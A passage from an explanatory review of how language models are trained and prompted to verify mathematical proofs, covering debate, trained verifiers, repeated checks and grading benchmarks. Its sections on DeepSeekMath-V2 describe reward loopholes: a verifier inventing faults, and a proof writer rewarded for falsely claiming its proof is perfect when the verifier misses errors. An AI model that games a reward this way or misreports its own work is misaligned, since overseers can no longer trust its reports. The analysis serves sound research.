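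Training can also improve how well a model judges the arguments it reads, which is the quantity $\delta$ in Liu and colleagues' version of the theory. In their method, a model writes eight solutions to a problem, and a program picks one with the most common answer and one with the second most common. The model reads both, in random order, and answers again. Training rewards right answers at both stages, so the model has to learn to reject the more common answer when it is wrong.

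They then ran debates with five agents and one exchange. These are the results for Qwen3 8B on the AIME and on the AMC, the competition that leads to it:

| Training and method | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, vote of 5 | 79.0% | 28.0% | 23.3% |
| Ordinary training, debate | 77.5% | 26.7% | 24.7% |
| Debate training, vote of 5 | 80.0% | 33.3% | 25.6% |
| Debate training, debate | 88.0% | 37.9% | 32.2% |
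| Debate training, vote of 32 | 93.6% | 43.4% | 34.4% |

Debate improved on the first vote by 4.6 to 8 points after the models were trained to debate, but didn't help after ordinary training. This is some of the best evidence that debate can help in mathematics. The effect was smaller for two smaller models, and on MATH-500 debate raised Qwen3 8B's score by only 0.2 points and lowered the 4B model's score by 1.1.

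The debate used ten replies, twice as many as the vote of five, and Liu and colleagues don't report a vote of ten. If accuracy rises by the same amount each time the number of votes doubles, a vote of ten would score about 85% on the AMC and 37% and 29% on the two AIME sets. Debate would still lead, but by only about 1 to 3 points. Some of the improvement over ordinary training may also come from training on more replies, since debate training added as many as eight per problem.

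The method does little to correct mistakes the model makes every time, because the model never practises on problems where all eight of its first solutions are wrong. The method drops these problems, and those where all eight are right, because ordinary training works by comparing right solutions with wrong ones.

### Advice to a particular peer

Agents often change their answers without examining anyone's reasoning. In one debate that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, three agents were asked what someone having fun feels. Two chose "pleasure" and one chose "laughter", and after one exchange all three had switched to the other answer.

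Bao, Du and colleagues tried to prevent this in *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) with a method called TrueMAD. Before each revision, every agent writes advice to each of the others about the recipient's solution. The agent can point out an error, support a correct step or ask a question, and the recipient decides what to do with the advice. Four agents write 12 pieces of advice per round.

On 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, a vote after ordinary debate among copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B was right 29.6% of the time, and a vote after TrueMAD 34.8%. (The model scored only 23.1% alone, so it was probably not using its long reasoning mode.) GPT-4.1-mini's agents gained about as much, rising from 62.9% to 67.3%. To test whether the extra text alone explained the gain, Bao and colleagues spent the same number of calls in other ways:

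| What each Qwen agent received before revising | Agents' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Peers' solutions only | 29.8% |
| Plus three general notes on the group's answers | 31.5% |
| Plus three critiques of its own answer by itself | 33.3% |
| Plus advice from each of three peers | 35.4% |

Self-critique accounts for most of the gain. Advice from peers adds another 2 points, or about two problems, which is small next to the variation between runs. Over five rounds, TrueMAD generates 20 solutions and 48 pieces of advice per problem, or 68 outputs in total, but it was not compared with a vote among 68 solutions.

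On problems that at most one of the four agents got right at first, 14.7% of the agents' answers were right after TrueMAD, compared with 7.6% after ordinary debate. When a single agent had the right answer, the chance that at least one other would have it in the next round was 55% with TrueMAD and 25% with ordinary debate. TrueMAD therefore seems to help a lone correct agent persuade others, which ordinary debate does badly. Even with TrueMAD, about 85% of the final answers on these problems were wrong. Some of these were problems that all four agents got wrong at first, and Bao and colleagues don't expect advice to correct those reliably.

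### Overturning the majority

One can also change how the result of a debate is processed, rather than the debate itself. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) trains a set of decision trees to predict when the lone agent in a two-to-one split is right. The trees use 22 features of the debate, such as how often agents changed position, whether the minority introduced new arguments, and GPT-4o's ratings of the reasoning on each side. The agents were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, each assigned a different character.

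The three agents ended in a two-to-one split on 76 of 137 GSM8K problems, and the lone agent was right on 16 of those. The rule overturned the majority 11 times, correctly each time, which raised accuracy from 70.8% to 78.8%. Across six sets of questions, it made 39 correct changes and 9 incorrect ones.

The perfect record on GSM8K is weaker evidence than it looks, because eleven successes in a row would not be surprising with a true success rate of 80%. He and colleagues also chose each set's threshold using the same predictions they scored, which they acknowledge may have inflated the gains. The debates scored oddly low, given that GPT-4o-mini alone scored 91.1% on GSM8K in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Much of the rule's gain may therefore be accuracy that the debate had lost.

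The rule costs little beyond the GPT-4o ratings, but it needs a set of earlier debates with known answers. It also can't act when all the agents agree, so it couldn't correct 24 of the 40 errors on GSM8K. A confident minority can mislead it too. In six of its nine wrong changes, an agent with a wrong answer had behaved much as agents with right answers do, for instance by keeping its answer or arguing with apparent confidence.

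### Two debaters before a judge

In another design, two debaters defend opposite answers and a judge, often a weaker model, chooses between them. The hope is that a judge that can't solve a problem can still tell which argument is flawed. Assigning sides could help catch confident errors because one debater has to argue against the answer that every model prefers. This only works if one of the two answers is right, which is always true when the question is whether a given proof is correct.

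Early support for debate came from a setting unlike mathematics. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges answered questions about stories they couldn't read, while the debaters could quote from the text. Judges answered more accurately after a debate than after hearing a single adviser, who might have been arguing for the wrong answer.

In a debate about a mathematics problem, the judge sees everything the debaters see, so the debaters' only advantage is greater skill. Kenton and colleagues tested this kind of debate in 2024 on several question sets, including GSM8K. Only one of the four judges answered more accurately with debate than alone, and more persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate.

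A smaller experiment that year used GSM8K alone. The researchers generated wrong answers with supporting solutions for 100 problems, so that each judge chose between a right and a wrong answer. The seven debaters and four judges ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o. Debate did not consistently beat the unaided judge, and it was only slightly better than a single adviser. Judges also showed some sign of favouring debaters from related models, which would be a problem if a judge shares a debater's mistakes. All these models are now old, so the experiments are weak evidence about current ones.

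Later tests of somewhat different designs in mathematics were no more encouraging. Zhang and colleagues tried a method in which one agent proposes an answer, another opposes it and a third decides. With GPT-4o-mini in all three roles, the method scored 51.9% on MATH, compared with 71.7% when the model answered directly. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-4o received the full records of three-agent debates and could overrule the majority. Over the six sets of questions, including GSM8K, it corrected 70 wrong votes and overturned 94 right ones.

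## Training models to find errors in their own proofs

The methods so far mostly use models that were not trained to judge proofs. A developer can instead reward a model for finding real faults, including faults in its own work, and this kind of training has produced the strongest results for self-verification. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeekMath-V2* how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model both to write proofs and to judge them. They started from the observation that models trained only on final answers often accepted wrong proofs, even ones with obvious flaws.

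### A verifier that could invent faults

Shao and colleagues began with the verifier. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write and repeatedly revise proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw got 0. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, lists the faults it finds and gives its own score $s'$. If the experts' score is $s$, the verifier earns

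$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|,$$

as long as its reply follows the required format.

This reward doesn't discourage a verifier from inventing faults, as long as its score is right. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because it divides by a quantity that can be zero. A verifier that gives it 0 but objects to a valid induction step instead still earns the full reward.

To close the loophole, the researchers added meta-verification, a second check that covers the verifier's criticisms. Experts rated whether the faults in the verifier's reports existed and justified its scores. The researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to give the same ratings, and multiplied its rating into the verifier's reward:

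$$R_V=R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

Meta-verification raised the average quality of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96 without changing the accuracy of its scores. The meta-verifier also supplied the quality ratings, so part of the rise may only mean that the verifier learned to write what the meta-verifier rates highly.

### Rewarding the writer for admitting a flaw

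The verifier then helped to train the proof writer. When the writer had to produce a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. The researchers therefore rewarded the assessment too. If the verifier gives the proof a score of $s$ and the writer gives it $s'$, the writer earns

$$R=R_{\text{format}}\cdot\bigl(0.76\,s+0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,R_{\text{meta}}\bigr),$$

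where $R_{\text{meta}}$ now rates the writer's assessment of its own proof. With the right format and a perfect rating for any accurate assessment, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Writer's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting failure earns more than falsely claiming success, though much less than solving the problem. But the reward does not train the writer to express degrees of doubt. Suppose that, by the writer's estimate, the verifier will give the proof a 1 with probability $p$ and a 0 otherwise. Claiming a 1 earns an average of $0.24p$ for the assessment, and claiming a 0 earns $0.24(1-p)$, so the writer should claim success whenever $p$ is above one half.

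The reward also depends on the verifier's score rather than on whether the proof is correct. If the verifier misses an error, a writer that declares its proof perfect earns the full 1.00, and training makes such replies more likely.

As the writer improved, the researchers needed labels for harder proofs. They ran the verifier several times on each new proof and used meta-verification to check any faults it reported. If they confirmed no faults in any of the runs, they labelled the proof correct. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. In quality checks, its labels agreed well with expert judgments.

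### Contest results and the model's own scores

For the hardest problems, the trained model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs in light of the criticisms, for up to 16 rounds or until one passed all 64 checks. Human experts graded the results:

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
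| Putnam 2024 (for undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The proofs of all 20 solved problems had passed all 64 checks. Shao and colleagues report that the model "typically" identified the real faults in its proofs of the other four. This is encouraging evidence that the model's scores track outside grades, but four failures are far too few to estimate how often it catches faulty proofs.

A larger test used the 31 problems on the IMO 2024 shortlist. The model made 32 separate series of attempts at each problem, and the proofs it rated highest got much higher grades than average. But DeepSeek's own verifier gave those grades, and the model had learned to predict the verifier's scores.

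### Training on answers and verdicts together

Two papers from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025 describe training small models to solve problems and judge their own solutions at the same time (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*; Liu, Liang and colleagues, *Trust, But Verify*). An answer key determined the rewards for both tasks, since it shows whether an answer is right and therefore whether the model judged it correctly.

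Both report large gains in verification accuracy, but the gains are hard to judge without a baseline. The baseline in the last column is roughly how often a checker would be right if it accepted every answer or rejected every answer, whichever is more accurate.

| Model and problems | Verdicts right before | Verdicts right after | Same verdict every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 7B, MATH500 | 73.2% | 87.2% | 83.6% |
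| Zhang and colleagues, 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 38.0% | 56.7% | 57.0% |
| Liu and colleagues, 1.5B, five sets | 26.8% | 74.5% | 75.6% |
| Liu and colleagues, 7B, five sets | 46.6% | 69.2% | 57.1% |

("Before" means the original model in the first two rows, and a model that trained only on solving in the last two.)

In the middle two rows, the trained models did no better than a checker that rejects everything. Training probably stopped them from accepting nearly every answer, which is useful but doesn't require them to recognize particular mistakes. The 7B models did somewhat better than a checker that gives every answer the same verdict, but the accuracy and F1 score for the first row imply that the model caught only about a quarter of its wrong answers, while rejecting about 1% of its right ones.

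An example in *Trust, But Verify* shows how a check can repeat the original mistake. The problem asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. A model without the extra training answered 222 and checked that it was divisible by 2 and 3, but never checked divisibility by 5. The jointly trained model answered 2220 and checked both the final zero and the sum of the digits.

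Models that got better at judging their own answers barely got better at solving problems. Liu and colleagues' 1.5B model went from 24.0% to 24.4%, and their 7B model from 41.7% to 42.9%. Zhang and colleagues took a vote among 16 attempts by their 7B model, giving extra weight to the answers it judged correct. This beat a plain vote on four of five problem sets, by 0.6 to 3 points, but lost by 2.7 points on AIME 2025. Weighting can't change the result when all 16 attempts agree. Chen and colleagues, however, found that learning to self-verify did make models better at solving problems.

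The first paper's reward also neglects the most confident errors. For flagging a wrong answer, the model earns

$$\frac{2\times\text{number of right attempts at the problem}}{\text{number of attempts}}.$$

If seven of eight attempts are right, the model gets a reward of 1.75 for flagging the wrong one. If only one is right, it gets 0.25 for flagging a wrong one, and if all eight are wrong, it gets nothing. The model therefore never gets a reward for catching a mistake it makes on every attempt.

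### Checking and revising without extra training

A good procedure can also improve the results of existing models. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, put Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 separately through the same loop. The model writes a solution and tries to improve it. A different prompt then tells the model to grade the solution strictly and list every critical error and every gap in the justification, without fixing any. In an optional step, the model rereads the list and deletes mistaken complaints. It then revises the solution and grades it again. The loop accepts a solution only if it passes five checks out of five.

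With each of the three models, the loop solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025. When MathArena had the same models choose the best of 32 solutions, they scored between 21.4% and 38.1%. MathArena also tested the loop with Gemini on a 2025 contest for university students. It scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for Gemini alone.

These results measure how many problems the loop solves, and better checking is only one possible reason for the gain. Extra thinking may be another, since Gemini almost always used up its limit of 32,768 thinking tokens on the first attempt and the second step gave it another 32,768. Huang and Yang did not measure how often the grader caught errors. In their experience it seldom missed a critical one, and they expected a few more runs to catch any it did miss, which is true only if the runs don't all miss the same errors.

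### When one objection rejects a proof

*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much repeated checks help. Pessimistic verification checks a proof several times and rejects it if any check finds an error. On 1,000 olympiad proofs graded by experts, one check by GPT-5-mini wrongly rejected about 8% of the correct proofs and caught about 66% of the incorrect ones, the latter figure inferred from its F1 score.

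If each check has a catch rate of $c$ and a false rejection rate of $r$, and the checks are independent, then $n$ checks give

$$\text{catch rate}=1-(1-c)^n,\qquad \text{false rejection rate}=1-(1-r)^n.$$

Now suppose the checks share a blind spot, so that a share $h$ of the wrong proofs contains only errors that no check ever flags. For a single check to keep its overall catch rate of $c$, it must flag the other wrong proofs with probability $c/(1-h)$. The catch rate is then

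$$(1-h)\left[1-\left(1-\frac{c}{1-h}\right)^n\right],$$

which can never exceed $1-h$. With GPT-5-mini's rates and a blind spot of 20%, the results are:

| Checks | Catch rate, independent checks | Catch rate, shared blind spot | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 66% | 8% |
| 3 | 96% | 79.6% | 22% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 80.0% | 44% |

When the checks share a blind spot, going from three checks to seven catches almost no additional errors but doubles the number of correct proofs the procedure rejects. The remaining errors are confident in the sense that every check accepts the proof.

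The best version in the study first checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops at the first error. With up to seven checks, it caught 82% of the wrong proofs and rejected 15% of the right ones. Both rates rose much less than they would have with seven independent checks. This suggests that the checks often agreed, though the comparison is rough because the later checks focus on parts of the proof. A majority vote among repeated checks hardly helped, since the vote also misses any flaw that most checks miss.

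Some of the rejections counted as false were probably correct. The researchers reviewed 20 proofs that expert graders had marked correct but GPT-5 had rejected, and concluded that nine contained a critical error the graders had missed. They found minor faults in nine more and judged GPT-5's objections to the other two baseless. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, they judged 18 of 20 objections baseless.

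The researchers also used these checks in a loop like Huang and Yang's. On IMO 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 of 42 points in a single attempt, 17 with twelve checks of the whole proof, and 22 with the version that divides the proof. The loops used about eight to ten times as many tokens as the single attempt, so better checking may not explain the whole gain. The score on Problem 5 fell from 6 points to 4 in both loops.

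Training and repeated checks can also work together. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 proofs with expert annotations, using a reward that compares the model's reasons with the experts'. Most of these proofs were wrong, which could have taught the model to reject too many, so the researchers added about 1,200 repaired proofs. Their system accepts a proof only if it passes all eight checks. It reached an F1 score of 82.1 on a held-out set, well above GPT-5.5's score. The model trained on proofs of the same 245 problems whose solutions it was meant to grade, so it may do worse on new problems.

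### One model as writer and checker

A checker can miss the same errors as the writer even when it doesn't see the writer's reasoning. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a system for research problems that at first used the same model to write and check proofs in separate calls. The checker often missed subtle flaws, which led it to accept more incorrect proofs. The researchers attribute this to reasoning tendencies the writer and checker shared. They give no figures for this early version, so the size of the effect is unclear.

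In the current version, the checker has narrower tasks. It first compares the theorem in the proof with the original problem word by word, because models sometimes weakened a conclusion or added an assumption and then gave a correct proof of the wrong statement. It also looks up every cited result and checks that the parts of the argument together prove the full claim. It goes through the individual steps last.

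With GPT-5.5 as both writer and checker, the system accepted 17 of 214 proofs, and experts upheld all 17. One model can evidently fill both roles, at least if it is strong and the procedure is careful. But even if the system were wrong about 16% of the proofs it accepts, it would still get 17 out of 17 right about one time in 20. Because experts' verdicts cover only accepted proofs, the result also doesn't show what share of wrong proofs the checker caught or what share of correct ones it rejected. The system solved five of the 18 research projects that experts had proposed.

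### Gold at IMO 2026

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the most informative successor to DeepSeekMath-V2. The system scored 30 of 42 points at IMO 2026, one above the cutoff for a gold medal, though RedNote's model had a perfect score. The system combines the released version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra with two specialist models. One was trained on examples of proofs and verdicts. The other was trained by reinforcement learning with DeepSeek's reward for good proofs but without its reward for accurate self-assessment, so a system can apparently reach this level without rewarding accurate self-assessment in reinforcement learning.

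Each of the two specialists checks every proof eight times, and the system accepts a proof only if all 16 checks give it full marks. At the contest, the system accepted proofs of four problems, and the official graders gave all four full marks. It never accepted a proof of Problem 3 or 6, and the best attempts it submitted for those problems earned one point each. Its verdicts were right on all six problems, although its average scores for the two failed proofs were too high.

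Moshkov and colleagues also tested the checkers on 300 proofs from practice problems. A jury of three models from other developers (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) decided which proofs were correct.

| Rule for accepting a proof | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 checks by the released model | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| All 8 by the reinforcement specialist | 12.4% | 64.2% |
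| All 8 by the example-trained specialist | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| All 16 by the two specialists | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| At least 14 of those 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

Training the two specialists differently helped each catch wrong proofs that the other accepted. The example-trained specialist accepted eight wrong proofs. The other specialist rejected six of them, and the released model rejected two. If the released model's misses had been unrelated to those of the example-trained specialist, it would have been expected to reject five or six, so the two models probably miss some of the same kinds of errors.

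One of the accepted proofs relied on a symmetry that doesn't hold, and a counterexample refutes its conclusion. All three models gave it full marks in all 24 checks, eight per model, while the jury gave it 0. But the jury also gave too much credit to the failed proofs of Problems 3 and 6, so the true rate of false acceptances may be higher than 1.1%.

The system can solve many problems even though its checkers reject four-fifths of the correct proofs. A false rejection only delays the system, because it keeps the proof, can revise it, and needs only one accepted proof per problem. Someone who wants a verdict on a single proof doesn't have that advantage.

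The share of accepted proofs that are wrong again depends on how many candidates are right. With the error rates of the 16-check rule, about 6% of accepted proofs would be wrong if half the candidates were right, but 53% would be wrong if only one in 20 were right. The 53% figure is probably too high for an ordinary search, because the 300 proofs included an unusually large share of difficult cases. On five of the 30 practice problems, the system accepted nothing in eight rounds, which allow for 1,728 attempts per problem. Some of those rejections were undeserved, since the jury gave the highest-ranked proofs of the five problems 21 of 35 points.

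## How often model graders accept wrong proofs

A grader's accuracy in judging a single finished proof may depend on whether it also has a reference solution or a marking scheme. A reference solution is a known correct solution that the grader can compare with the proof, and a marking scheme sets out how many points each part of the argument earns. Competition problems usually come with both, but new theorems don't come with either.

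### With a reference solution

Grayzel gave models a problem, a reference solution and a candidate proof from IMO-GradingBench, but no marking scheme, and compared their verdicts with experts' grades. On a sample of 200 proofs, the cheap open models GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with the experts 87.5% and 86.0% of the time, and the leading models Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.5% and 84.0%. These differences are within the margin of error. Grading all 200 proofs cost 32 cents with GPT-OSS and $32.45 with Opus.

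This measure of agreement also counts all the proofs that were easy to fail. The published scores imply that Opus accepted 25 of the 143 proofs that the experts had failed, Gemini 26, GPT-OSS 20 and DeepSeek 16. Opus and Gemini, the two leading models, each accepted more than one in six of the wrong proofs, even with a correct solution to compare against.

Grayzel ran only the cheap models on the full set of 1,000 proofs, of which the experts had passed 341. These counts follow from the published rates:

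| Who has to pass the proof | Wrong proofs accepted (of 659) | Right proofs rejected (of 341) | Share of accepted proofs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 183 | 16 | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 38 | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63 | 64 | 19% |
| Any two of the three | 107 | 30 | 26% |
| All three | 45 | 76 | 15% |

Requiring all three models to agree raised precision to 85.5%, but the experts had failed about one in seven of the proofs accepted this way. All three models accepted the same 45 wrong proofs, whereas only about three would be expected if their false acceptances were independent. Adding Gemma's vote to the other two changed only one verdict.

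Many of these shared errors involved borderline proofs. The experts had given 32 of the 45 proofs a 4 or a 5, but the models could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so a model that judged a proof mostly right had to round its grade up to a pass or down to almost nothing. The other 13 proofs had an expert grade of 3 or less and made up about 4% of the proofs the three models accepted. Grayzel also had GPT-5.5 regrade 25 of the 45 without seeing any earlier grades. It agreed with the experts on 15 and with the cheap models on 10, but this is weak evidence because GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes.

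The rule was stricter on a second set of 435 expert-graded proofs, ProofBench, where the three models together accepted only 7 of 341 wrong proofs but rejected 39 of 94 right ones. Gemma had the lowest Cohen's kappa of the three on IMO-GradingBench but the highest on ProofBench, while DeepSeek went from highest to lowest. A grader chosen for its score on one set of proofs may therefore have quite different error rates on another.

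### Without a reference solution

Ospanov and colleagues had models grade 48 solutions to USAMO 2025 problems, into which the researchers had inserted errors, with and without the reference solution and marking scheme. They measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences in grade most heavily. Two experts agreed with each other at 0.76. With the reference solution and marking scheme, every model scored below 0.70, which some educational testers treat as the minimum for automated scoring. Without them, no model exceeded 0.53.

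The average effect of the help was 0.06, much smaller than those two limits suggest. Some small models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, did better without it, because they often failed to follow the reference solution and made things up about it. The benefit evidently depends on whether the model can understand the solution, and its size is uncertain because the test included only 48 proofs of six problems.

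The graders also tended to err by being too generous. The table shows results for four models that had the reference solution and the marking scheme. In the first two columns of figures, each model graded every proof 16 times, and only its most common grade counted.

| Model | Kappa, most common of 16 grades | Average excess over the experts' grade (of 7) | Kappa, arguing for each grade | Average excess, arguing for each grade |
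|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.66 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | +1.38 | 0.63 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | +1.81 | 0.57 | −0.98 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 | +2.15 | 0.35 | +0.20 |

In the last two columns, the model wrote the strongest argument it could for each grade from 0 to 7. It then rated how fair each argument was, rating the promising ones more times, and a program chose the grade. This removed most of the excess generosity in two models' grades but made a third model too harsh. Kimi's grades were then right on average but still inaccurate for individual proofs. The method needs a reference solution, because both the arguments and the ratings refer to it.

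In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) gave six models proofs from three sets of olympiad problems, including the 1,000 in IMO-GradingBench. The models had no reference or marking scheme and only had to decide whether each proof was correct. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of wrong proofs caught and the share of right proofs passed, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results look far better than those on the 48 proofs, but judging a proof right or wrong is easier than grading it from 0 to 7, and Ospanov and colleagues had designed their errors to be subtle.

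The small models differed from the leading ones almost entirely in false acceptances. On average, they accepted wrong proofs 13.3 points more often, while the two groups' rates of false rejection differed by only 1.1 points. Naik and colleagues read some of the false acceptances and found two patterns. Sometimes the grader repeated the flawed step in its own explanation and approved it, as when GPT-OSS-120B accepted a proof that combined two inequalities in an invalid way. At other times the grader identified a gap in the proof, filled it, and accepted the proof as though the writer had filled it.

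The strictest of the study's three prompts told the grader to go through the proof step by step. It brought false acceptances close to zero for most models, but it also lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points. If GPT-5.2 caught at least as many wrong proofs as before, the share of right proofs it passed must have fallen by at least about 55 points.

Naik and colleagues then used a program to search for prompts that would lead GPT-OSS-120B to the errors in 140 wrong proofs. It found twelve, each with a different emphasis, such as looking for false lemmas or trying to repair the proof. For 137 of the 140 proofs, at least one prompt led the model to the error that GPT-5-mini had marked using the reference solution. With the strictest prompt alone, the model found 108 of the errors. So the model could recognize most of these errors but often missed them with a general prompt. The search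 used the marked errors, though, and a user who does not know where the error is cannot tell which of the twelve prompts gives the right verdict. With some of the prompts, the model also rejected more than a third of the correct proofs.

To get a usable grader, they combined eight prompts in twelve calls and accepted a proof if at least eight calls passed it. On IMO-GradingBench, GPT-OSS-120B then accepted 14% of the wrong proofs and rejected 14% of the right ones, although the search had used 200 of these proofs for tuning. Asking the best single prompt twelve times did not work as well, which is what one would expect if repeated checks tend to miss the same errors. (For GPT-5.2, the study gives a false acceptance rate of 5% but calls 14% lower than that, so either the number or the comparison is wrong.)

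Grayzel tested the same model on the same benchmark, with a reference solution and a single call, and found 18% false acceptances and 11% false rejections. The comparison is rough because Grayzel counted a grade of 6 as a pass and Naik and colleagues did not. It does suggest that several different checks can make up for much of the benefit of a reference solution on olympiad problems, where a good model can often work out a solution itself.

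### University mathematics

The model graders in *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) were much more lenient. The study collected more than 1,300 proofs from five models, for 272 problems from upper-undergraduate and early graduate courses in subjects from graph theory to complex analysis. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs and passed 67.7%. Seven models then graded the same proofs, using a rubric for each problem that GPT-5.2 Pro had drafted and the experts had revised. The table shows three of the seven models, with some figures calculated from the published pass rates.

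| Grader | Proofs passed | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected | Share of accepted proofs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 9% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2% | 27% |

GPT-5.2 Pro had the lowest rate of false acceptances but still accepted more than a third of the wrong proofs. DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was closest to the experts', which Gonzalez and colleagues count as the best alignment on strictness. But it was close partly because its errors cancelled out. It rejected about one in eight right proofs and accepted two in five wrong ones. If half the proofs had been wrong instead of a third, 29% of the proofs GPT-5.2 Pro accepted would have been wrong.

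Some of these false acceptances are again near misses. A proof needed a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 to pass, and many analysis proofs got 0.75 for errors such as confusing uniform with pointwise convergence. Such an error is still fatal if someone wants to build on the proof.

Grading errors varied by subject, so an overall figure for a grader's leniency would hide scores that were too high in one subject and too low in another. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were 0.36 too high on average and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, scores from DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 were about 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts didn't need standard steps in a contour integral to be spelled out, while the models marked proofs down without them, and that combinatorics proofs can look well organized without establishing what they need to.

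Changing the instructions did little. The same graders remained lenient when the researchers asked for a strict pass or fail instead of a score. The researchers also tried a rubric that penalized using advanced theorems without proof, and GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts fell only from 0.69 to 0.67. They take this as a sign that a model's own standard of rigour overrides the rubric. The evidence for that is weak, because the experts had graded by the original rubric, so a grader that followed the new one would not have agreed with them any better. Qwen and Llama, but not GPT-5.2 Pro, had a slight tendency to give higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting.

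### Research proofs

Samples of expert-checked proofs in research mathematics are small. *LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) extracted lemmas from new preprints and used a program to add the definitions each one needed. The first round, in September 2025, produced about 240 usable lemmas. Each model tried to prove them, and another call to the same model judged the proofs. Mathematicians then read 44 of the proofs that passed.

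| Model as writer and judge | Proofs its judge passed | Passed proofs that experts confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.3% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.9% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 67% |

With 10 to 20 proofs per model, any of these confirmation rates could easily be off by 15 points or more. They also depend on how many of the proofs were right to begin with, so a low rate doesn't show that a judge was lax. GPT-5 accepted 12.3% of the proofs it graded, and about a sixth of those were wrong, so it wrongly accepted about 2% of all the proofs. Most of the proofs were probably wrong, and if so, it accepted only 2% or 3% of the wrong ones. In the university test, GPT-5.2 Pro accepted 38% of the wrong proofs, but the share of its accepted proofs that were wrong was also about a sixth, because most of the proofs it graded were right.

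Peyronnet and colleagues ran a third round with newer models on 120 lemmas from April 2026. They expected the judges to be at least as reliable as in the first round, but experts had not yet checked any of the proofs, and the judges disagreed widely. GPT-5.5 passed 49 of its own 120 proofs, and Gemini 3.1 passed 79 of them. Of Gemini's proofs, GPT-5.5 passed 37 and Gemini passed 83. The two judges therefore disagreed on at least 30 proofs in the first set and 46 in the second, and one of them must have been wrong each time. Of the three judges, only Gemini passed more of Gemini's proofs than of GPT-5.5's, which may mean it accepted its own mistakes more readily.

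In an earlier round of testing on 358 lemmas, GPT-5 accepted 106 of its own proofs when it judged each one as a whole, but only 55 when every step had to pass. Peyronnet and colleagues think the step-by-step method is too strict because it rejected proofs over imprecisions that a mathematician would ignore.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tries to make strict grading more useful by having a model rewrite each step in more detail instead of looking for faults. The model must also say whether each part of the step comes from the proof itself, the outside literature or routine background. It can mark a step as verified only if every outside result has a proof or a precise citation. It can mark a step as flawed only if it can point to a specific error, which it then has to reconsider. The method rejects the proof if the model makes no progress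 on the remaining steps after five further attempts.

Sun tested this on 21 expert-checked proofs from First Proof, ten of them wrong. Ordinary checking of the whole proof caught eight of the ten. The two it missed presented false claims about unfamiliar mathematics in an orderly, formal style, much like the false background claims in Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's examples. The strict method rejected all ten wrong proofs, but it also rejected three of the eleven right ones. One concerned a subgroup of a certain kind of Lie group, which specialists take to be a group of matrices unless told otherwise. The model rejected the proof because it did not apply this convention.

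The method caught all ten wrong proofs, which is encouraging, but a method that misses a quarter of wrong proofs would still catch all ten about one time in 18. The details of the three rejections matter more. A strict grader rejects claims it can't support, and in new mathematics many of those claims will be true.

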